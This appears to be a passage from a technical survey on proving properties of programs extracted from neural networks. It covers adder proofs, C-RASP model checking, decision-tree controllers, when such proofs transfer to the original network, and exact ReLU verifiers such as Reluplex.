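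These are all measurements on samples of text, and Hayes and colleagues do not prove that any program agrees with its head. Somani's program heads do have proofs, but these cover only the rebuilt network.

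## What can be proven about the extracted program?

Because an extracted program is ordinary code, researchers can prove that it gives the right answer for inputs of every length, always stops, keeps its values within certain bounds, or always gives the same output as a second program. These proofs do not show that the network has the same properties. The programs verified so far are small and include an adder, short counting programs, and decision trees that play simple games or balance a pole.

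### A proof for the binary adder

The adder that MIPS extracted works through two lists of bits, starting with the ones column. In column $i$ it adds the bits $a_i$ and $b_i$ to the carry $c_i$, then writes an output bit $s_i$ and passes a new carry $c_{i+1}$ to the next column. The first carry, $c_0$, is 0.

The proof begins with a single column, whose three bits add up to 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program sets the output bit to 1 when the total is odd, and the new carry to 1 when the total is greater than 1.

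| $a_k + b_k + c_k$ | $s_k$ | $c_{k+1}$ | $s_k + 2c_{k+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first and last columns of the table agree in every row, so

$$s_k + 2c_{k+1} = a_k + b_k + c_k$$

The next step is a claim about the first $k$ columns together:

$$\sum_{i<k} s_i 2^i + c_k 2^k = \sum_{i<k} (a_i + b_i)\,2^i$$

The right side is the sum of the digits read so far. The left side is the output so far plus the carry, which is worth $2^k$ because it enters column $k$ next. This claim is a loop invariant, meaning that it holds before the loop starts and after every pass.

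Induction proves it. When $k = 0$ the program has read nothing and the carry is 0, so both sides equal 0. Now suppose the claim holds for some $k$. After one more column, the left side becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i<k+1} s_i 2^i + c_{k+1} 2^{k+1}
&= \sum_{i<k} s_i 2^i + 2^k (s_k + 2c_{k+1}) \\
&= \sum_{i<k} s_i 2^i + 2^k (a_k + b_k + c_k) \\
&= \Big(\sum_{i<k} s_i 2^i + c_k 2^k\Big) + 2^k (a_k + b_k) \\
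&= \sum_{i<k+1} (a_i + b_i)\,2^i
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses the equation for a single column, and the last line uses the claim for $k$. The claim therefore holds for $k + 1$, and so for lists of every length.

The Python program returns only the output bits and discards the final carry. If it adds 3 and 1 in two columns, both output bits are 0 and the 4 is lost with the carry. For lists of length $n$, the output therefore equals the sum only when the sum is less than $2^n$. A correctness theorem must assume this bound, and also that the two lists have equal length and contain only zeros and ones.

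No finite test can replace the induction, which covers lists of every length. A computer could prove the ten-column case by trying all $2^{20}$ (about a million) pairs of ten-bit lists, but 64 columns allow about $3 \times 10^{38}$ pairs, too many to try. Any finite test also has a longest list, and a program that began to drop carries just beyond that length would pass. The induction rules out such a program because its step applies to every column.

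Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to verify that their adder is correct for any binary numbers, not only those in the test set. They did this by hand and list automating it as future work.

### Termination, bounds and equivalence

Proving that the adder terminates is easy because each pass of its loop uses up one pair of bits and the lists are finite. For loops with no fixed number of passes, the usual method is to find a whole number that shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero. Bounds often follow from an invariant. For example, the MIPS program that sums the last five numbers outputs a value between 0 and 45 if every input is between 0 and 9.

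That program also shows how to prove two pieces of code equivalent. Michaud and colleagues print both the readable version and the one that MIPS produced without simplifying the network first. In the unsimplified version, the variables $a$ to $e$ start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and each pass mixes them in sums such as $b - c - d - e + x + 480$. Let $x_n$ be the latest input, and count any input before the start of the list as 0. After every pass,

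$$
\begin{aligned}
a &= 198 - x_{n-1} - x_{n-2} \\
b &= -11 + x_n + 2x_{n-1} + x_{n-2} + x_{n-3} + x_{n-4} \\
c &= -3 + x_{n-1} + x_{n-2} + x_{n-3} + x_{n-4} \\
d &= 483 - (x_n + x_{n-1} + x_{n-2} + x_{n-3} + x_{n-4}) \\
e &= x_{n-1} + x_{n-4}
\end{aligned}
$$

These equations hold at the start, and substituting them into the program's update lines gives the same equations for the next input. The program outputs $483 - d$, which is the sum of the last five inputs, so the two versions agree on lists of every length. Once someone has found the five equations, checking them is routine algebra.

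*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives proofs that an extracted controller is exactly equivalent to its target for inputs of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. Software checks a finite list of transitions, and an induction argument, which the researchers checked, extends the result to every length. Extending the equivalence result to the trained neural controller requires further assumptions.

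### Checking counting programs automatically

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, automate the whole proof for C-RASP, the counting language related to transformers. A C-RASP program is a list of rules that a computer evaluates at each position of a string. This one recognises balanced brackets, where `#` means "how many times so far":

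```
L = #[
R = #]
V = L < R
D = (#V = 0) and (L = R)
```

`V` is true wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The program accepts a string if `D`, the last rule, is true at the final position. The string `[]][` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the program rejects it because `V` is true at the third symbol.

Jiang and colleagues translate the rules into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which each variable is an endless stream of values. A Lustre program can look up a variable's previous value, so each count becomes a running total. To represent a finite string as a stream, the translation adds an end marker followed by a filler symbol that repeats forever.

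The model checker Kind2 then uses SMT solvers to try to prove a stated property for every possible input stream. For example, to show that program A accepts only strings that program B also accepts, Kind2 must prove that whenever the end marker arrives, either A has rejected the string or B has accepted it. Similar properties express that two programs are equivalent or that a program accepts every string. If a property fails, Kind2 produces a stream that translates back into a counterexample string.

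The researchers tested this on 18 sets of strings, such as balanced brackets or some a's followed by some b's. The programs they print have 2 to 20 rules. In one experiment, they started from a correct program and searched for a smaller equivalent by making random edits. Kind2 compared each promising candidate with the original, and any counterexample was added to the examples that guided the search. The search succeeded for 15 of the 18 sets within the 300-second limit. Successful runs took 4 to 27 rounds, and Kind2 ran for 10 to 91 seconds per run, or a few seconds per round.

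In a second experiment, the search had to find a program that fit a set of labelled examples and accepted only strings that a given specification program accepts. It succeeded for 11 of the 18. In the failed cases of both experiments, the search did not find a fully accurate program in time. C-RASP also cannot express some sets, such as the set of strings with an even number of a's.

The same experiments show why the final check is useful. For a set called D₂, a program learned from examples alone classified all 200 held-out strings correctly but misclassified two of the 800 strings used to train it.

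The search learned all of these programs from labelled strings, not from a network's weights, so the results show that such code is practical to verify but are not evidence about what any transformer computes. The programs that Huang and colleagues decompiled from transformers would be good candidates for the same verification, at least those that meet the conditions for conversion to C-RASP.

### Replacing a controller with a decision tree

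If the program will replace the network, a proof about the program is enough. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) takes this approach to control. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state, such as which way to move a paddle given the position and speed of a ball. A network can learn a policy through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards. The paper's method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree compares one number at a time with a threshold until it reaches an action, so it is equivalent to nested if-statements.

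VIPER copies the network's behaviour without examining its weights. It first records what the network does and trains a tree on those examples. The tree then plays, VIPER records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and it trains a new tree on all the examples so far. Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER picks examples in proportion to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

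$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows if the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network plays from then on. $V(s)$ is the total if the network chooses this action too. The difference between them is large where a wrong move would be disastrous and zero where every move is equally good. With states weighted by this difference, a tree needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for an earlier method without the weighting.

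| Task | Tree size | What Bastani and colleagues proved | Reward: tree / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | How far each of five states can shift without changing the action | 21 / 21 |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | The player never loses, after a repair | 250 / 250 |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes suffice | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps | 200 / 200 |
| Cart-pole, balancing in place | 3 nodes | The system settles from any state in a small region | 200 / no network used |
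| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 nodes | Nothing | 4,014 / 4,189 |

The trees lost no measurable reward on Pong or cart-pole. The tree for half-cheetah lost about 4%, and the researchers did not try to verify it.

In toy Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so by induction the game never ends. The first attempt at a proof failed. Although the tree had scored perfectly in 50 games, the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge. The network did not fail on this counterexample, so the fault came from the imitation, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed the problem, as did making the paddle slightly longer, and each proof took less than five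 seconds.

Verifying the tree was also much faster than verifying a network. The shift calculation for Atari Pong took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a leading neural network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on a comparable network for four of the states, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

The cart-pole results are weaker. The ten-step guarantee covers a small part of a 200-step run and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the extracted tree nor the original network was stable when balancing in place. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a new tree to imitate a conventional control algorithm, so the stability theorem applies to a program that was not extracted from a neural network.

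### Longer guarantees for tree controllers

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* that a ten-step guarantee may provide little assurance about later steps. They trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and tried to verify each for 200 steps, but none passed. For 20 of the trees, they also found specific starting states from which the pole fell or the cart left the track. One of these trees had a nearly perfect average score and failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the fault.

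The verifier tracks whole regions of states. It starts with a box containing every allowed starting state and splits it at the tree's thresholds into pieces that each lead to a single action. It then moves every piece forward one step, enlarging it slightly so that it misses no reachable state, and repeats the process. If no piece ever reaches an unsafe state, the program is proven safe from every allowed starting state. If one does, the program may have a real fault, or the enlargement alone may have caused the overlap.

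König and colleagues also use the failures for training, tracing each unsafe piece back several steps and starting half of the new training runs from there. They applied this to trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, with no network to imitate. On cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 64 to at least 93, compared with 85 for the same procedure without the counterexamples. No tree was verified for 200 steps, usually because the verifier ran out of memory first. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a second task, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps, and scores improved slightly.

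*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extends imitation to a harder problem. Farooq and Iqbal trained decision trees to imitate networks that steer five to seven simulated drones, which send each other messages while searching a grid for targets. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and chose the same action as its network 97.9% of the time. They then checked the trees with PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour. For five drones, 16 of 18 properties held, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, which was 0.3%. The drones did not meet the requirement to find all targets within 200 steps at least half the time.

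These results are weaker than a proof about the trees. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal checked the drones in pairs and estimated how the others would behave from 1,000 simulated runs. They do not claim the resulting probabilities are guaranteed upper bounds.

### What limits proofs about any program

No verifier can settle every question about every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether they eventually stop. C-RASP is much simpler than Python, but Jiang and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide for every C-RASP program whether it recognises a trivial language, such as one that contains no strings. Kind2 can prove many individual claims, but there must be some it cannot settle.

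Programs with a fixed amount of memory avoid this problem. The adder only has to remember one carry bit between columns, so a verifier can compare it with another fixed-memory program by checking every combination of memory states the two can reach. The result holds for lists of any length. C-RASP counts can grow without limit, so there may be infinitely many states to check.

Even when a proof is possible in principle, it may be impractical because the extracted program may be just a lookup table. Any function with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a table with one row per input. The adder's table has only sixteen rows, but the table for a function of 64 bits has about $2 \times 10^{19}$. If the table has no pattern, a proof about it must check every row, which takes as long as testing every input. The adder's proof is short because one equation describes every column.

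Large decision trees have some of the same drawbacks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree. A solver may still verify such a tree, but a person who can't follow the code is less likely to find a useful invariant or notice a behaviour that the specification omits. Larger trees also divide the state space into more pieces, which makes verification harder.

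The specification may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their sets as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print for it accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. Another program looks for a b when it should look for an a. These may only be printing errors. But if such a program served as the specification, Kind2 would correctly certify that a new program with the same error matched it.

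A specification for a controller also needs a model of the controller's environment. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their Atari Pong tree wins, because they had no description of how the game moves from one state to the next. Their tree also received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, so their analysis does not cover reading those values from the screen.

For many tasks, nobody can write a full specification. Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer or of a picture that contains a pedestrian, as they do for addition or losing at Pong. This is much of the reason people train networks for such tasks instead of programming them. A trusted reference program could serve as the specification, but anyone who had one could run it instead. For these tasks, people can still prove narrower properties, such as that an output stays within a certain range or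 that small changes to an input never alter the decision.

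## When does a proof about the program carry over to the network?

A proof about P can carry over to M even if the two are not identical. It is enough that, on every input in D, their scores are close and P's highest score is well above the rest.

### The transfer condition

Suppose the program gives each candidate answer $t$ a score $P_t(x)$, just as the network gives it a logit $M_t(x)$. Let $c$ be the candidate that the program scores highest on input $x$. The transfer condition has two premises, and both must hold for every $x$ in D:

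$$|M_t(x) - P_t(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every candidate } t$$

$$P_c(x) - P_t(x) > 2\delta \quad \text{for every rival } t \neq c$$

The network then chooses $c$ too, because

$$M_c(x) \;\ge\; P_c(x) - \delta \;>\; P_t(x) + \delta \;\ge\; M_t(x)$$

The lead has to exceed $2\delta$, not just $\delta$, because the network may both score $c$ lower than the program does and score the rival higher.

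If $\delta = 0.1$ and a program scores its choice at 1.0 and the only rival at 0.7, the lead is 0.3, which is more than $2\delta = 0.2$. In the worst case the network scores them at 0.9 and 0.8, so the same candidate wins by 0.1. If someone has also proven that the program's choice meets the specification throughout D, the network's choice meets it there too.

Each premise is necessary for the guarantee, as small changes to the example show.

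| What is missing | Scores from P | Possible scores from M | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's lead is only 0.15 | 1.00 and 0.85 | 0.90 and 0.95 | M chooses the rival |
| One logit differs by 0.4 | 1.0 and 0.7 | 1.0 and 1.1 | M chooses the rival |
| The comparison omits a third candidate | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.8, plus 1.5 for the third | M chooses the third |
| The bound $\delta$ misses one input in D | 1.0 and 0.7 | Any | No guarantee on that input |
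| Nobody has proven P correct | 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.8 | M and P may both be wrong |

Many extracted programs, such as the four-line quotation mark program, return an answer without scores, but the margin can come from the circuit instead. If the logits of the network M and the circuit C are within $\delta$ of each other, C's top answer leads by more than $2\delta$, and the program P always returns C's top answer, then P also returns M's top answer.

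Small errors can add up along the chain from M to C to P. Suppose P scores two candidates at 1.0 and 0.7, C scores them at 0.9 and 0.8, and M scores them at 0.8 and 0.9. Each score changes by only 0.1 between P and C and between C and M, but M and P choose different candidates. Since M's scores can differ from P's by up to 0.2, P's top candidate would need a lead of more than 0.4 to guarantee that M chooses it too. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* that if M is numerically close to C and C to P, M need not be as close to P, whereas if each pair always makes the same choice, M and P do too.

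The lead also matters in practice. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) compares a trusted network with a pruned copy of it, and notes that two networks can be numerically close over a whole region and still classify some inputs differently. It therefore requires the copy to make the same choice only where the trusted network is confident. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and if it gives $c$ a probability of at least $q$, then $c$ leads every rival by at least $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 55% is enough. Applied to an extracted program, this condition would remove from D every input on which the program gives its choice a probability below 55%.

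Proving the premises is the difficult part. Teuber and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks always make the same choice is coNP-complete, even for networks with the simple ReLU nonlinearity, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that most SMT solvers can't handle exponentials, which appear in the softmax of a transformer's attention. A later section explains how researchers certify a value of $\delta$ for a circuit.

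### What random testing can establish

Suppose researchers draw 3,000 inputs at random from D, and a program and its network agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate were $p$, the probability of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most about 0.1% of D. In general, if $n$ random inputs show no disagreement, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about $3/n$.

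If D contains $10^{10}$ inputs, 0.1% of it is ten million, and an adversary can search for those inputs instead of choosing at random. Reducing the bound to a single input would take about 30 billion random samples, which is more than the 10 billion checks needed to test every input once.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive, and that nobody used the test inputs to select the program. When both assumptions hold and an occasional error is tolerable, a 0.1% bound may be enough, but it doesn't satisfy the transfer condition, which allows no exceptions.

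### Inputs outside the domain

A program can match its network closely on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. To test for this, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) built simplified versions of trained transformers and compared each with its original in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

The researchers' main networks had two layers and predicted closing brackets. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The researchers then tested the networks on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, strings with new patterns, and strings with deeper nesting. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their matching opening brackets. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

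Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention head in the second layer, which finds the opening bracket that still needs closing. One method kept only the directions in which the head's queries and keys vary most. With 4 of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on patterns seen in training, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few typical values had a similar effect. The simplified networks preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but partly lost the exact depth, which the original needed for harder strings.

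Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, as in Transformer Programs. This version was faithful on both familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it erred in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original. This kind of mismatch is more dangerous for a safety proof, because a proof could show that the simplified version is correct on inputs where the network is wrong.

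Similar gaps appeared in four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time produced networks that matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy a word from earlier in the code. With that head's queries and keys reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified network matched the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages.

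The researchers found no gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the right bracket, or on a command-translation task with new combinations of a known verb. All the networks were small, and the experiments simplified only one part at a time, so the size of the gaps they did find may not carry over to large models or complete circuits. But a single disagreement disproves an exact match, so those gaps are firmer evidence than the tests that found none.

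### Outputs, ablations and backup routes

The transfer condition guarantees only the network's highest-scoring choice, but language models often sample the next token according to its probability. In the worked example, the network may give logits of 0.9 and 0.8. With only two candidates, the rival would then be chosen 47.5% of the time. To keep that chance below 1%, the network would need a lead of about 4.6 and the program a lead of about 4.8. A specification for one token also does not cover the rest of the text.

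A circuit may match its network under one kind of ablation but not another. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit always adds 0.4 to the logit of the right answer, which leads by 0.3. Setting the neuron to zero changes the answer, but freezing it at its average value does not. If the neuron's value varies across inputs, freezing it at the average may also miss cases where the neuron changes the answer.

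In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of activation values had a large effect. They used a program to predict which neurons in a small transformer would be active, then overwrote the neurons with those predictions. When they set each neuron they predicted to be active to a deliberately high value, the network's final answer changed on at most about 1.3% of inputs. With the same predictions but no amplification, it changed on 24.9%.

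A network may also have more than one route to the same answer. For example, two attention heads might each raise the correct logit enough to produce the correct answer without the other. A researcher who removes one and sees no change may leave it out of the circuit, so the program describes only the remaining head. A proof that the program never gives a certain answer when that head is inactive may then not hold for the network, because the other head may supply the answer. Researchers have measured such a backup route in GPT-2, as a later section explains.

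### Several explanations for one network

More than one circuit may match a network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits.

Researchers ran every possible circuit in a network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

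The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a candidate location, they copied its values from one run of the network into another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 locations.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. For a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not give a unique answer in these experiments.

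Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the uniqueness of an explanation matters, since an explanation may be useful for prediction or control even if others are also valid. I don't think uniqueness matters for transferring a proof about outputs. If P provably makes the same choice as M throughout D, the proof carries over even if many other programs match M equally well.

Uniqueness matters more for claims about how the network works. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". Only the first method requires computing whether both inputs are 1. A proof that the program never computes a certain quantity, such as a person's ethnicity, therefore doesn't show that the network never computes it. The choice of program also matters for inputs outside D, where programs that agree on all of D may give different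 answers.

### Checking a program part by part

Comparing the inside of a program with the inside of its network can rule out some explanations that match the network only in their outputs. Palumbo and colleagues propose four conditions, which they call axioms, for doing this systematically. They divide the network and the program into the same number of consecutive stages. For each stage $i$, a function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a function $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations.

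| Axiom | What must match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After the first $i$ parts, the network's translated state equals the program's state |
| Component equivalence | Given the network's translated state as input, part $i$ of the program produces the network's next translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer stays the same when the program replaces the first $i$ parts |
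| Component replaceability | The network's final answer stays the same when the program replaces only part $i$ |

Each axiom allows exceptions on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Writing $M_{\le i}$ and $P_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ parts, prefix equivalence requires

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\alpha_i(M_{\le i}(x)) = P_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over inputs. Checking the parts separately is not enough, because their errors can accumulate. If each of 20 parts is wrong on 5% of inputs, and on different inputs each time, the complete program could be wrong on all of them.

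Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT. Each clause in a 2-SAT formula requires at least one of two statements to be true, such as "$x_0$ is true or $x_1$ is false". The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

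According to the extracted program, the first layer groups the symbols into clauses and the second tries out assignments. The program describes 34 neurons in the second layer, each of which responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

The description of the first layer matched on every test formula, ignoring the order of the two statements in a clause. Palumbo and colleagues report this as $\epsilon \approx 0.0000374$, the 95% upper bound for no mismatches in 80,000 samples. The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 samples, and it also doesn't rule out rare exceptions.

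The second-layer neurons were described in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments and predicts that a neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more detailed one is a decision tree, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on how often each program was wrong.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about at least one neuron | Different final answer from the network |
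|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The program with the simpler description predicted the network's answers more accurately than the other program did, but was less accurate at predicting its neuron activations. A researcher who compared only outputs would therefore choose the program that describes the mechanism less accurately.

The result of such a test also depends on when two internal states count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. They found no mismatches when they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place and compared those, the explanation failed on essentially every input. All of these results are statistical estimates for a chosen distribution, so none proves that a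 program matches its network throughout a domain.

### Testing a logical program inside a transformer

Palumbo and colleagues studied their network first and then wrote a program to describe it. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, start with a program and test whether a trained network follows it. Their task is to add 1 to a binary number, and the program is in B-RASP, a version of RASP whose variables are all true or false. For an $n$-bit number $b_1 \ldots b_n$, it computes output bit $k$ in three steps:

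$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \cdots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k$$

$B_k$ copies the original bit. $C_k$ is the carry, which is 1 only if every bit to the right is 1. $Y_k$ is the output, and $\oplus$ means exclusive or.

Lu and colleagues turn the program into a causal model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others and so predicts the effect of changing one of them. For example, adding 1 to 0101 gives 0110. The second bit from the left stays 1 because the carry into it is 0. In the calculation for 0111, that carry is 1. If a researcher copies this carry into the calculation for 0101 and changes nothing else, the program predicts that the second output bit will change to 0.

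To run the same test on the network, the researchers had to know where it stores the carry. They used an automated search for a single direction in the network's activations that behaves like the carry when its value is swapped for the value from another run. They trained the search on 2,000 pairs of inputs and tested the result on 1,000 new pairs, separately for each output position. The score is the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's prediction. Random guessing would give about 0.5.

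In two-layer transformers trained on 16-bit numbers, the copied bit scored 0.98, the carry 0.96 and the output 0.97. The copied bit scored highest in the first attention layer, the carry in the first MLP and the output in the second MLP, as expected from the program's structure. Average scores for numbers of 8 to 24 bits ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

Several controls make it unlikely that the search would have found a match no matter which program was tested. In an untrained network, all three variables scored about 0.5. When the researchers replaced the exclusive or in the final step with "and" or "or", the output variable scored 0.52 and 0.54. They also tried a simpler method that finds directions from which a variable can be read. It read the variables correctly at least 97% of the time, but swapping values along those directions gave the predicted output only 68–82% of the time, so information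 that can be read from a network at some point is not necessarily what the network uses there.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust this kind of search. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that it can create an illusion of understanding, for instance when a swap activates a pathway that is normally dormant. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that even good explanations can count as illusions under the critics' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the critics trained and evaluated the method.

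The controls don't fully resolve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raise, because the altered programs compute wrong sums and so are easy to reject. A program that finds the rightmost 0 and flips it along with every bit to its right would be harder to reject. It also adds 1 correctly, but it uses the position of that 0 instead of the B-RASP program's carry for each bit.

One proof behind this work establishes which sets of strings B-RASP-style transformers can recognise, but it assumes that each attention head selects a single position. Lu and colleagues note that no such guarantee covers the softmax attention in their networks. The evidence that the trained networks follow the program is statistical, and a score of 0.96 means that 4% of the tested swaps did not give the predicted result.

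For numbers of up to 16 bits, the evidence that the networks answer correctly is stronger than the evidence about how they work. The training and test sets together contained all 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, so perfect accuracy on both shows that a network adds 1 correctly to every one of them, even without an extracted program. For 24 bits, each test set held 25,000 of about 16.8 million numbers, so a network with a perfect test score could still, at 95% confidence, give wrong answers for up to about 2,000 of them.

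## What can be proven about the original network directly?

A neural network verifier works on M itself, so it needs no circuit or extracted program. The user supplies the network's weights, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs. The verifier tries to prove the claim for every point in the region or find a counterexample. Verifiers now settle most of the problems that researchers use to compare them, including some on a network with 138 million weights. However, most of those problems concern small changes to a single input, and the transformers in them are far simpler than language models.

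### A verifier on two neurons

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the main methods:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is active when its input is positive. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 3.

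The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value that each quantity could take. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, as does $h_2$. Their total is therefore at most 4, which does not prove the claim. The bound is loose because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, even though $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$.

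Splitting the problem by which units are active removes the looseness, because the network is linear within each case.

| Active units | Formula for $y$ | Largest possible $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$ | 2 |
| Only $h_1$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| Only $h_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The four cases cover every input, so $y$ is at most 2, and the claim that it never exceeds 3 is true.

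### Exact solving

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) automated this kind of case analysis in Reluplex. To prove that $y$ never exceeds 3, Reluplex searches for an input that makes $y$ greater than 3. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and first satisfies only the linear constraints. It might set $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 and both hidden units to 1.6, which gives $y = 3.2$ but breaks the rule that ReLU(0) is 0. Reluplex then repairs the broken rules one at a time, and splits a unit into an active and an inactive case only if the repairs keep failing. Here every attempt ends in a contradiction such as $2x_1 > 3$, so $y$ never exceeds 3.

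Each extra unit can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which gives up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original proofs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In that competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

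Some verification problems will probably always be slow to solve. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A competition benchmark called SAT ReLU demonstrates the connection by encoding logic puzzles in networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

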